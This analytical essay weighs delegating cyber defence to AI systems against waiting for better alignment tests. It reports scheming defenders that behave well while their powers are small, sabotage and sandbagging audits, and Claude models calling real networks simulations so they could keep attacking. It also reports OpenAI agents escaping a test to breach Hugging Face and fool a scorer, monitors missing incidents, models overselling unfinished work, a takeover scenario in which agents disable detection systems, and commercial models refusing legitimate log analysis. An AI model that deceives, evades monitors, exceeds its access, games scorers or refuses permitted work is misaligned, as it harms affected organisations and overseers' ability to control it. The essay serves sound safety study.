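Tewari gives companies three choices: deploy an AI system fully, wait, or run a pilot that costs something and earns nothing yet. A pilot beats waiting exactly when the improvement it brings to the later decision is worth more than the pilot costs. In one of his illustrations, today's system would capture only a fifth of future progress. The pilot is worth 0.117, waiting 0.014 and full deployment −0.098, so the company should run the pilot now and leave full deployment for later. If the system could capture four fifths of future progress, full deployment would be worth 0.358 and the company should deploy at once.

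In Tewari's model, a pilot teaches the company how to use AI, not whether the AI is safe, and the amount the company will learn is known in advance. He stresses that a pilot is worth running only for lessons that still apply after the AI model is replaced. A security team that learns to keep good logs, restore systems quickly and recognise false alarms can use those skills with any defender. A clean record is evidence about the alignment of one AI model, and most of that evidence is lost if the developer replaces the model every few months. Partial delegation therefore works best with a defender that stays in service for a long time, which conflicts with the need to keep up with stronger rogue AIs.

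A developer can also run a pilot by choosing who gets a strong model first. Suppose it gives security teams at hospitals and power companies a model that is very good at finding software flaws, some months before anyone else gets it. The model searches for flaws and drafts repairs, and the teams decide whether to install each repair. This is already a small trust handoff, because a team might miss a hole that the model deliberately left in a repair.

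The teams would learn how many of the reported flaws were real and whether the repairs worked. They would also learn whether the model stayed inside the systems it had permission to search, which is a concern because most of the companies' pauses in 2026 followed break-ins by their own agents. They would learn much less about what the model would do if it could install repairs itself. The programme's main benefit is a head start over people who would misuse the model, which is worth having but provides little evidence about alignment.

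### Limits borrowed from administrative law

Governments have long given power to bodies that know more than their overseers and may drift from their purpose. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks for lessons in American administrative law, which governs how Congress and the courts control expert agencies. He mainly discusses using AI to write and apply rules about AI, but the lessons are also relevant to AI defenders.

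When Congress delegates power to an agency, it must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and on questions of great importance it must state very clearly what it is delegating. Caputo suggests that people might similarly keep some decisions for themselves, such as where to set the thresholds at which an AI's dangers become critical and how the military uses autonomous AI. At the least, an AI working on these decisions would need substantial human instruction and oversight. For a hospital's AI defender, the principle might be to contain intrusions while keeping patient care running. The hospital might also forbid it to change its own permissions or delete its logs.

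Courts often can't judge whether an agency's technical decision was right, so they check whether the agency considered the evidence and gave its real reasons, and they reject justifications invented afterwards. Agencies must also usually publish proposed rules and let the public respond. Caputo thinks AIs should have to explain themselves in a similar way and take public comments into account. In one of his examples, an AI decides how a company spends its limited budget for safety testing, explains its choices, and needs a person's approval for any very large shift.

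These procedures suit decisions that take weeks. A defender that cuts off an infected machine in seconds can't first ask for public comment, so its owners would have to apply the procedures to its standing rules and review its actions afterwards. A misaligned defender could also give convincing reasons that weren't its real ones. Caputo hopes that tools for inspecting a model's internals and monitoring its written reasoning could eventually give better assurance than courts get from human agencies. Those tools aren't yet reliable enough for that. He calls his analysis preliminary and accepts that administrative law fits AI badly in many places.

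His comparison also suggests a risk in letting an AI defender interpret its own limits. In 2024 the Supreme Court decided that judges had given agencies too much freedom to interpret the laws that define their own powers. An AI defender would have the same freedom if it decided which emergencies justified exceeding its limits.

### Whether small powers predict large ones

Partial delegation relies on a defender's past conduct, but a scheming defender can tell when its powers are too small to make defection worthwhile. A pilot has one advantage over a laboratory test, because the work is real and the defender can't dismiss it as an exercise. But the defender can still tell that it controls, say, ten machines rather than the whole network.

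Suppose there is a 20% chance that the grid's defender is misaligned, and that a misaligned defender has a 10% chance each month of doing something visibly wrong. After a year with a clean record, the chance that it is misaligned falls to 6.6%. But suppose half of the misaligned defenders are schemers that behave perfectly while their powers are small. The chance after a clean year is then 13.8%, and it stays above about 11% however long the trial lasts. A regulator who didn't account for schemers would estimate the risk at about half what it should be, and would raise an adaptive speed limit too quickly.

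The trial would still be useful because it would remove incompetent, careless or obviously misaligned defenders, which could cause serious accidents. But the misaligned defenders that were best at hiding would remain, so a long clean record gives the least assurance about the most important danger.

Herrmann and colleagues also consider an owner who learns by trial and error whether to delegate. In their early simulations, she converged on the best policy. This works because the agent behaves consistently, so past trials predict later ones. They may not if the agent is a schemer, which changes its behaviour when the stakes change. Herrmann and colleagues expect owners to learn less from trial and error as the stakes rise, even without scheming, because an owner cannot safely repeat a decision many times if it might end in disaster.

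Small grants of authority are most informative when the next grant resembles the last one. A defender that has quarantined a thousand laptops well will probably quarantine the next thousand well, but that record is much weaker evidence of what it would do with the power to shut down a national grid. Advocates of partial delegation can respond by making each step small, but at some step the defender gains enough power to defect successfully, and its earlier conduct can't show what it will do then.

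### Whether a pilot stays a pilot

In the grid example, the benefit of the limited grant depends on its limits holding. If a misaligned defender could use its foothold to gain wider control, its chance of causing a catastrophe might be 25% instead of 5%. The limited grant would then never be the best choice. The government should wait when the window risk is low and delegate fully when it is high.

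Limits can also fail because people loosen them. Tewari warns that a pilot with no rule for ending it can become a permanent expense. Similarly, a pilot of an AI defender may leave it with permanent authority, since its owners come to depend on it and nobody wants to be responsible for an intrusion that follows its removal. Commercial pressure also encourages people to loosen limits. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private firms adopt a new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage it might do to others.

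Many small grants of control can add up to a large one. Suppose a hundred hospitals each give copies of the same model control over their networks. Each grant looks modest and might pass a careful review, but if one copy is misaligned, the others probably are too. Together, the copies would control a hundred hospital networks, though nobody decided to give them that much control.

To prevent this, someone has to track the total authority that copies of a model hold across all the organisations using it, and apply the cap to that total. Each grant could also expire on a fixed date unless its owners renewed it, so that keeping a defender in place would require a decision. But if the hospitals depended on the defender by then, they would probably renew every grant.

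## Whether waiting brings better verification

Since a scheming AI could pass a pilot, developers need tests that expose it while it is still behaving well. Waiting for such tests is worthwhile only if they are good enough to change the decision whether to rely on the AI.

In the power grid example, suppose a test catches a share d of the 200 misaligned defenders and wrongly fails a share f of the 800 aligned ones. Rejecting the misaligned ones prevents 100d catastrophes, because half of them would have caused one. But every government that rejects its defender faces the 15% rogue risk, which adds 30d + 120f catastrophes. Rejection helps only if 70d is greater than 120f, so the test must catch misaligned defenders at least 1.7 times as often as it fails aligned ones. Below that ratio, governments gain nothing by waiting for the test.

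### How often audits catch a planted flaw

An alignment audit is a systematic search for hidden aims or bad tendencies in a model. Nobody knows which real models have hidden aims, so researchers test audits on models they have deliberately given hidden aims. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and had four teams investigate it without telling them what the objective was.

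In a later trial, reported in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work and left two benign. An automated agent ran about 2,100 test conversations with the five models. A researcher then had two hours to identify the saboteurs, and he classified all five models correctly. He put the probability of being a saboteur above 97% for each actual saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

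In the grid example, a perfect test justifies a window risk of up to 7.2%. But five models, three saboteurs and two benign, are too few to show that a test is perfect. A test that catches only 37% of saboteurs would still find all three about one time in twenty, and a test that wrongly fails 78% of benign models would clear both about as often. The saboteurs had also received no training in hiding their sabotage. Even so, the automated agent working alone pointed to only one of them. The signs of the other two disappeared when it averaged over thousands of conversations, and the researcher found them by reading the most suspicious ones.

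Redwood Research led a much harder trial, reported in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026). A human expert, playing a misaligned AI researcher, ran ten new AI safety experiments honestly and then sabotaged them, producing 10 honest records and 12 sabotaged ones. Twenty-five auditors carried out 104 audits. For each one they had 90 minutes of working time, the full research record, help from AI models and permission to rerun the experiments. They knew each record had an even chance of being sabotaged.

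The auditors did little better than chance. At one threshold of suspicion they caught 51% of the sabotaged records and wrongly accused 31% of the honest ones. At a lower threshold they caught 82% and wrongly accused 73%. They fully identified only 17% of the individual acts of sabotage they encountered.

A test with either pair of figures would not help the government in the grid example. With the first pair, 350 of the 1,000 defenders fail and 102 of those are misaligned. Using a failed defender therefore carries a 14.6% risk, just below the 15% risk of going without, so a sensible government would use it anyway. The second pair is much worse, since the test fails misaligned defenders only 1.1 times as often as aligned ones.

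The comparison is loose because the auditors checked research, not defenders. The expert already knew each experiment's true result, which a real saboteur might not. On the other hand, real sabotage may be much rarer than one record in two, which makes an alarm less believable. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if 1% of records were sabotaged, only about 1.6% of the records auditors flagged would be sabotaged.

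The newest AI models may already audit better than people. Shenoy and colleagues also score auditors by how often they rate a sabotaged record as more suspicious than an honest one, so guessing would score 50%. People scored 59%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 73% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 74%, although the models could not run experiments. If the ratings for honest and sabotaged records followed bell curves of equal width, an auditor scoring 73% could cut the government's later risk from 10% to about 8.8%. That would justify a window risk of about 1.4%, while an auditor scoring 59% would bring almost no benefit. The gap between the models and the people could be due to chance, since there were only ten experiments.

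A test also has to convince people who didn't run it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a contest in which investigators try to identify models that are sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse on a test than they could. The investigators win only if they are at least 90% confident that each sandbagging model is sandbagging and no more than 50% confident that any honest model is. They must also support each accusation with evidence that a referee finds clear. Officials would need similarly clear evidence before giving up a defender that might have protected them, especially if the vendor insisted that the alarm was false.

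### What a model writes and what goes on inside it

Developers look for signs of trouble by reading a model's written reasoning or having other models read it. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents that tested this method. During hacking exercises, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

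In July the company explained the first three incidents largely by citing the models' written statements that they were attacking a simulation. It has since withdrawn that explanation. The evidence available to the models pointed to the real internet, and their reasoning favored conclusions that let them continue. Researchers reran the worst case, which involved Claude Mythos 5, after editing the record to make it more obvious that the model was on the real internet. The model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but mostly continued. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

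Anthropic then checked whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents. New monitors that watch actions and block them as they happen catch this behaviour reliably. Monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed one of the three, the Mythos 5 case, because they also accepted the model's reasoning. None of the three incidents involved a model trying to hide anything.

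GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less monitorable than that of earlier models, which is a step back for this method. Kokotajlo feared companies would make this trade under competitive pressure. A defender that acts in seconds may have little time to write anything, so its owners might have to judge it by its actions.

Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, gave weak evidence that some of Mythos 5's statements were more confident than its internal state or inconsistent with it. This is a useful lead, but it is too weak to decide whether to entrust a power grid to an AI.

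Outside evaluators also depend on what developers let them see. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute tested four models for willingness to sabotage safety research and ability to tell a test from real use. The institute could read the full reasoning of the three Anthropic models but not of OpenAI's GPT-5. A government could improve its verification without waiting for new methods by demanding this access.

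### When a model can recognise a test

In one OpenAI training run in 2025, the rate at which the model showed awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. Suppose a quarter of the misaligned defenders in the grid example recognise the test and pass it for that reason. The test then catches 60% of misaligned defenders instead of 80%, which raises the later risk from 5.6% to 7% and lowers the highest window risk that justifies waiting from 4.7% to about 3.2%. The government would still believe that its test caught 80%.

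Models' awareness of tests also makes it hard to tell whether they have improved. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 situation as a simulation and tried it on several models. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic thinks changes in training may explain part of the drop, but the newer models took harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is cautious about what this implies for the real world. Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

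The incidents also show the danger of a model treating the real world as a test. Developers usually worry about the reverse, that a model will recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use. A defender that mistook a real emergency for a drill might cut off a hospital's network because it thought no patients were connected.

### Many partial tests instead of one proof

Some researchers don't expect proof of alignment in time and want to combine weaker tests. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes perhaps half a dozen largely independent ways to catch misalignment in AIs about as capable as human experts, including behavioural tests, interpretability and monitoring after release. If one of them finds signs of misalignment, the developer looks for the cause, goes back to an earlier stage of training and tries again. No single method would be reliable enough, but the essay argues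 that it would be extremely hard for a model to get past all of them.

The gain from more tests depends on their errors being independent. Suppose each test catches 40% of misaligned defenders and wrongly fails 5% of aligned ones. One test would leave the government with a later risk of 7.8%. If it uses six independent tests and rejects any defender that fails one, it catches 95% of misaligned defenders and wrongly rejects 26% of aligned ones, and the risk falls to 6.5%. But if half of the misaligned defenders can pass all six tests, the risk is about 9.8%, hardly better than delegating at once. Six tests that all rely on the defender behaving naturally may be little better than one.

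Retraining after an alarm also changes the result. In the original example, a government whose defender failed went without one. Suppose instead that the developer retrains failed defenders until they pass, and that this aligns three quarters of the misaligned ones, while the rest only learn to pass. Every government then has a defender, and the later risk falls from 5.6% to 4%. If retraining aligns only half of the misaligned defenders, the risk rises to 6%, and the governments would have been safer without it. The essay warns that when a model passes only after many rounds, training may have selected it merely for passing. It suggests that excellent, varied tests might remain reliable through thousands of rounds, while two or three tests could become unreliable after a handful.

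Developers would need a way to turn all this into a decision. One option is a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them, and OpenAI made its own safety-case proposal in September 2026. The AI Futures Project, whose estimates Gan uses, guesses that a strict version, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. A safety case forces a developer to state its assumptions, such as how often its tests miss a schemer, so that others can challenge them. It can't improve the tests, and a case built on the audits of sabotaged research would still be affected by their 31% false alarms.

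### Setting AIs to work on alignment

Some of the most striking progress of 2026 came from AIs doing alignment research. In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) reported an experiment in which agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten known failures in small models, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. They proposed and tried training methods, and saw their scores on three to five benchmarks. The researchers kept one more benchmark hidden from the agents to check whether the improvement was genuine.

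The agents' leading methods beat the untrained model on the secret benchmark for all ten failures, and their gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers contributed 30 ideas, covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on each of the seven, after 6.4 hours on average. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and perfect behaviour on deception, and the researchers closed 20%.

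The contest favored the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat the results as a direct comparison, and conclude only that agents can supply promising methods on a scale people can't match. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

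For the choice about defenders, such work mainly lowers the chance that a defender is misaligned. If it cut that chance in the grid example from 20% to 10%, the delegation risk would halve to 5%, even without a better test. But it would be hard to know whether the chance had fallen, because schemers may also do well on benchmarks.

Chen and colleagues limit their claim to failures that researchers can already measure. They contrast these with problems where flawed human judgement lets mistakes through, such as supervising an AI more capable than its supervisor or getting a model to reveal what it knows. Detecting a schemer belongs with these harder problems, on which there has also been some progress. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) addresses how people could supervise AIs smarter than themselves. The company's agents worked on a simplified version of the problem,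 training a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one, and Anthropic says they outperformed human researchers. It also found that teams of agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents do, which is a concern for a plan to have thousands of them work together.

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes how AIs behave on work that can't be scored automatically. Greenblatt used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long, difficult tasks and found that the models often oversold unfinished work and sometimes cheated without making it clear. Copies of the model acting as reviewers often believed them. He thinks AIs are learning to make their work look good faster than they are learning to make it good, especially where checking is hard. He doesn't regard this as deliberate sabotage. His tasks were also harder than most people's.

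Greenblatt sees about a 70% chance that these particular problems will shrink greatly within a year. He also thinks similar ones will very likely persist in work so hard to check that human experts often disagree about it. Much alignment research is like this. Since auditors also did poorly when they examined sabotaged research, a company could spend its waiting time collecting impressive findings without knowing which were true.

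### How much time the protection needs

Gan has tried to calculate how long safety research would take. His model starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI surpasses the best human experts at virtually everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months, with a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control. In the model, a company divides its computing power, which doubles every six months, among customers, research into stronger models, and safety research.

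A regulator promises to keep the danger at any moment at or below a rate of 0.0492 a month, which would mean a 4.8% chance of catastrophe if that rate lasted a month. It also promises that no stage of AI progress will arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay could let a rival overtake. The whole period can therefore last at most 30 months.

Without any safety research, the danger from simply having the final model would be 2.82 a month, which means a catastrophe after about 11 days on average. This is about 57 times the cap, so safety research has to halve the danger about 5.8 times. At the usual 5% share of computing power, each month of safety research removes 8.3% of all later danger. Giving it all the computing power makes it only 2.74 times as fast, because of diminishing returns. One halving then takes 2.9 months, so bringing the danger down to the cap takes at least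 17.2 months.

That fits within 30 months, but with less room than it seems, because the company must also build the stronger models. If research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, even 30 months of safety research alone would be too short, and no policy would make it possible to keep both promises.

Under Gan's solution, the company spends the first 12 months on safety research alone and then follows the original development schedule a year late. By then it has four times as much computing power, so development needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest goes to safety research. The company can keep both promises if research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At 69%, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed in the baseline scenario. Customers get nothing until month 30. If research is between 57% and 69% as productive as assumed,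 Gan can't say whether any policy would work.

All of these inputs are judgments. The 75%, the 18 months and the length of the delay come from the AI Futures Project. Gan derived the productivity of safety research, which matters most, from the group's guess that strict safety cases would cut the risk to 40%. He did this by treating that regime as a year-long pause, which he calls a modelling assumption. Nobody has measured how much a month of research reduces the risk. Gan notes that other forecasters put the starting risk at 25%, and that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%. The model also leaves out attacks by other people's rogue AIs, so it estimates how much waiting might achieve but only part of the harm it would do.

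The answer depends on what research discovers as well as how fast. If half of the early knowledge stopped applying to stronger models, the plan would need research more productive than Gan assumes. If safety research achieved nothing, slowing down could do harm. One rule he studies, which shifts computing power away from building stronger models, would then raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the world would spend longer with dangerous systems.

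Some of the gains from safety research don't require delay, so crediting them all to waiting overstates its value. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), considers a case in which the company moves computing power from customers to safety research early on, while stronger models still arrive on schedule. In the same scenario, this cuts the risk from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower.

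### Whether the tests can keep up

Waiting may not bring better verification, because models may improve faster than the methods for checking them. Anthropic says that improving monitoring gets harder as models advance. *Putting up Bumpers* predicts that its approach will start failing once AIs are far better than people at reasoning about AI safety, because they might get around its tests in ways no human tester had imagined.

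Advocates of continued progress reply that researchers can't study the dangers of strong models by looking at weak ones. The essay expresses the hope that AIs at the level of human experts will do much of the safety research the next generation needs. The audits of sabotaged research lend this some support, since older AI models scored close to or below the human auditors and only the newest seemed to beat them. On this view, stopping too early would leave researchers with worse tools and with models too weak to show the dangers they need to study.

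Gan's model allows a rough test of this reply. With his baseline assumptions, the best time for a 12-month pause is at the beginning, because early knowledge protects everything that follows. This holds even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period. If half of the early knowledge also becomes obsolete, the best time moves to just after the ninth month, and the risk left after the pause is 27% instead of 30%. So in this model, expecting stronger AI models to make research easier is a weak reason to delay a pause unless early findings also go out of date quickly. Findings about a design could well go out of date quickly if developers later abandon it.

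The models that seem to audit better than people are also the newest ones, whose own alignment is most in doubt. If the auditor and the defender came from the same training process, they might share a hidden aim, and the auditor might pass the defender because of it. Using auditors from rival companies, as Plan A does with its monitors, reduces this danger. Older and better understood models would be safer auditors, but so far they don't catch enough.

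Nobody can yet say which side is right, because nobody has measured a trend. Researchers could test whether auditors improve by giving Shenoy and colleagues' 22 records to each new generation of models. To test whether saboteurs improve too, they would need to build new ones as capable as the newest models, try to make them succeed, and measure detection and false alarms each time. A developer asking for a year's delay could offer to publish these figures every few months. If detection fell with each generation, its rivals and its government would know that the delay was doing very little to improve verification.

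Laboratory work may also miss serious problems until something goes wrong outside the lab. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never given a model a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted targets. Its audits before release did not detect misalignment this severe, and it added such an exercise only after the incidents. Its first search for similar incidents covered about 141,000 records and missed one of the four. A second search covered about 481 million and found no others as serious. A developer that keeps its defenders away from all real work while it waits may not find out which tests it is missing.

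## What waiting costs while rogue AI grows stronger

Keeping AI defenders out of real work also leaves people exposed, and the harm depends on how dangerous the waiting period is. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guessed that an extra year of alignment research would lower the risk of launching superintelligence by about one percentage point, while natural disasters such as asteroid strikes add a risk of about one in a million a year. Delay would be an easy choice if natural disasters were the only danger during the wait. Delaying AI defenders is harder to judge because the danger during the wait comes from AI itself, and it is growing.

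### What AI agents did in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, in an environment meant to have no open internet access. Agents got out and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, later worked inside OpenAI with Greenblatt of Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

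According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing systems and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from controlling one system to having administrator access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

Hugging Face caught the attack itself, using software that sorts security alerts with a language model. Staff then closed the holes, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen credentials. They also had AI agents analyse a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions, which took hours instead of days. The commercial models they tried first refused the work because the log was full of real attack commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers.

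OpenAI was slower. On 27 June a monitoring tool had alerted it to strange activity in the same kind of test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. They took the service offline, and the tests resumed two days later. OpenAI discovered its part in the Hugging Face attack only after an alert on 19 July led it to agents attacking its own systems. The next day the two companies found they were looking at the same stolen credentials. OpenAI shut down the tests and, on 25 July, stopped all use of the model mainly responsible.

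The break-ins by Anthropic's models, described earlier, were smaller. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) that the incidents dated back to April, and that a malicious software package from Claude Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems. Anthropic found the incidents through its own searches, some of them months later.

In an October experiment, Trajectory Labs, a research firm, gave AI agents an impossible task and told them repeatedly never to give up. About 40 agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, for administrators' credentials and private test records. Epoch noticed and set up a channel through which the agents could write to its staff. In three hours they sent 487 messages and made 36,411 requests to a test address that Epoch had prepared. The agents reportedly ran on Google's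 Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch couldn't confirm which model was involved. This account comes from AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian blog post that relays other reporting.

Manifold Security, which sells AI security tools, has counted 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions their operators hadn't intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the cause. Nobody knows how many incidents stayed private. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* says that OpenAI and Anthropic could be investigating tens of thousands of breaches, but gives no source for the figure.

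### A nuisance or a catastrophe

None of these incidents came close to killing people or disabling a country. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with its public models, and OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

The agents' aims were also narrow. Their test scored them on whether they could exploit particular flaws. It had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model has ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. The October agents also had an impossible task. Developers can reduce this kind of trouble without advances in alignment research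 by removing impossible tasks and letting agents give up.

But a system with trivial aims can still do great harm if it is capable enough, and the July agents were more organised than expected. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately, but she found large teams in which some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she writes that the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating known six months earlier.

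In Cotra's takeover scenario, agents would first set up a hidden operation inside an AI company and disable the systems meant to find it. They would then draw newer and stronger models into the group. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the group would come to control it, and by then governments and armies might depend on the company's products. Cotra thinks agents will likely be capable of the first step within six months. She doesn't give a date for the rest, and one reader pointed out that most ways of seizing power, such as robot armies, wouldn't exist that soon.

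The evidence therefore shows rogue systems that are expensive and alarming, with some of the abilities a catastrophic one would need, but it doesn't show a system that wants lasting control or could keep it. Nor does it put a useful upper limit on the danger. If each of Manifold's 59 incidents had a 1% chance of turning into a catastrophe, there would still be a 55% chance that none did. Yet at four incidents a month, that would mean a rogue risk of about 4% a month. In the power grid example, waiting a year for the test was worthwhile only if the rogue risk was below about 0.4% a month, or less than one in a thousand per incident. The public record is far too short to distinguish between these two levels of risk.

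AI can also cause serious harm under human direction. In late November 2026 an AI-assisted attack hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, and millions of benefit claimants still couldn't use many of its online services on the fifth day, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The government hadn't said who was behind it. Even if people directed the attack, it suggests how much disruption a rogue AI with similar abilities could cause.

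### How fast the threat is growing

The UK AI Security Institute builds imitation company networks and tests whether AI models can take them over. In April 2026 it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a small, weakly defended network. On 1 December it published results for its hardest network, Zero Energy, which has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took control in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

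Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429 to crack the range, and GPT-6.2 Astra needed 15.4 hours and $168. AISI had planned to use the test for several months.

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. The models ran without their usual safeguards, and the network had automatic protection but no people or AI responding to alarms. One Windows security feature was off for technical reasons, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result doesn't show that a model could evade a capable security team.

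Broader measures also show rapid growth. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the institute gave a doubling time of 4.2 months for the length of task that models can complete 80% of the time on METR's tests, which mostly involve programming. At that rate, tasks become about seven times as long in a year. The public also learns about incidents late. For incidents in Manifold's list, the median time between an agent's first action and disclosure was 70 days, during which task length would grow by almost half at the same rate.

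In the grid example, waiting a year for the test was worthwhile when the rogue risk held steady at 0.3% a month. If the risk starts at 0.3% but doubles every 4.2 months, the window risk is about 10%, and the government should delegate at once. At that growth rate, waiting a year is worthwhile only if the risk starts below about 0.14% a month. Nobody has shown that the chance of catastrophe grows as fast as task length, but if it is growing, a forecast that assumes constant risk will understate the danger of waiting.

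Rogue AI's growth also makes the end of the wait more dangerous and a false alarm more harmful. In the original example, governments whose defenders fail the test face a 15% rogue risk. If rogue AI has become strong enough by then to raise this to 30%, the later risk rises from 5.6% to 9.2%, and waiting is worthwhile only if the window risk is below about 0.9%.

The institute has also tested the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers and keep running there. Success rates rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. These were controlled tests, and the institute cautions that a model might not do as well under real conditions. But a rogue AI that copied itself widely would survive the shutdown of its original machines. In the earlier foothold example, a 10% chance of this during the wait cut the highest acceptable window risk from 4.7% to about 2.7%.

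### When dangerous abilities reach everyone

So far the most capable agents have run on their developers' computers, where the developers can switch them off. The danger becomes harder to control when an open-weight model gains the same abilities, because people can remove its safeguards and its developer can't recall the copies.

Generous and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that open models were "not far behind" the best commercial ones. They also judged that AI did not yet appear to let individuals or small groups seriously threaten the survival of a society. Abiri (2025) says in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. This gap between countries matters here because Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models. A government would need to know how many months open models lag behind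 the best commercial ones in hacking ability, and neither source gives that figure.

How long open models lag behind affects when waiting becomes risky. Suppose the rogue risk is 0.1% a month until open models catch up in six months, and 0.8% a month after that. If the new alignment test is ready in six months, the window risk is 0.6%, and waiting for the test is clearly worthwhile. If the test takes a year, the window risk is 5.3%, which is above the 4.7% limit. So a government that is unsure how long the test will take should find out how long the lag is likely to last.

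The lag also gives defenders the head start that early-access programmes rely on. Open models help defenders too, because a company can keep one ready on its own computers, as Hugging Face recommends after its experience in July.

### Defences that need no trusted AI

People can reduce the risk during the wait without giving an AI defender any authority. After the Zero Energy test, the National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to disconnect systems that don't need the internet, deal with known flaws within hours instead of days, and take systems offline if they are too old to scan or repair. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* adds that organisations should be able to isolate and recover a compromised system while essential services keep running. The centre's deputy technology chief said the advice was not new, only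 more urgent.

Limits on access are just as important. Much of the damage at Hugging Face came from stolen credentials, and SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the familiar remedies still apply. Each account should have only the permissions it needs, credentials should expire quickly, and staff should watch for software accounts that behave strangely. Better staffing also helps. The July attack spread over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day.

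Whoever controls the computing power behind an attack can stop it. OpenAI disabled its agents by stopping the model. However, METR found that the message board had already gone quiet by the end of 13 July, after many agents' runs had ended for reasons METR couldn't establish. The chip inspections in Plan A would extend this control to countries, but they would do little against a rogue AI that had already copied itself elsewhere.

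AI can help with defence if people can check its output. Britain is using frontier AI in its cyber defences, and two earlier pilots have helped find and fix over a thousand potential flaws in government systems, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). An engineer can confirm a reported flaw by reproducing it, then test the repair before installing it. A misaligned tool could withhold a flaw it found, but the system would be no worse off than before. Running a second tool from another company would make such omissions easier to notice.

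An AI's summary of logs is harder to check than a flaw it reports. METR's investigators had over a thousand very long records to study, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. A person can check a sample of the entries behind an AI's summary, but can't be sure that the summary left nothing out.

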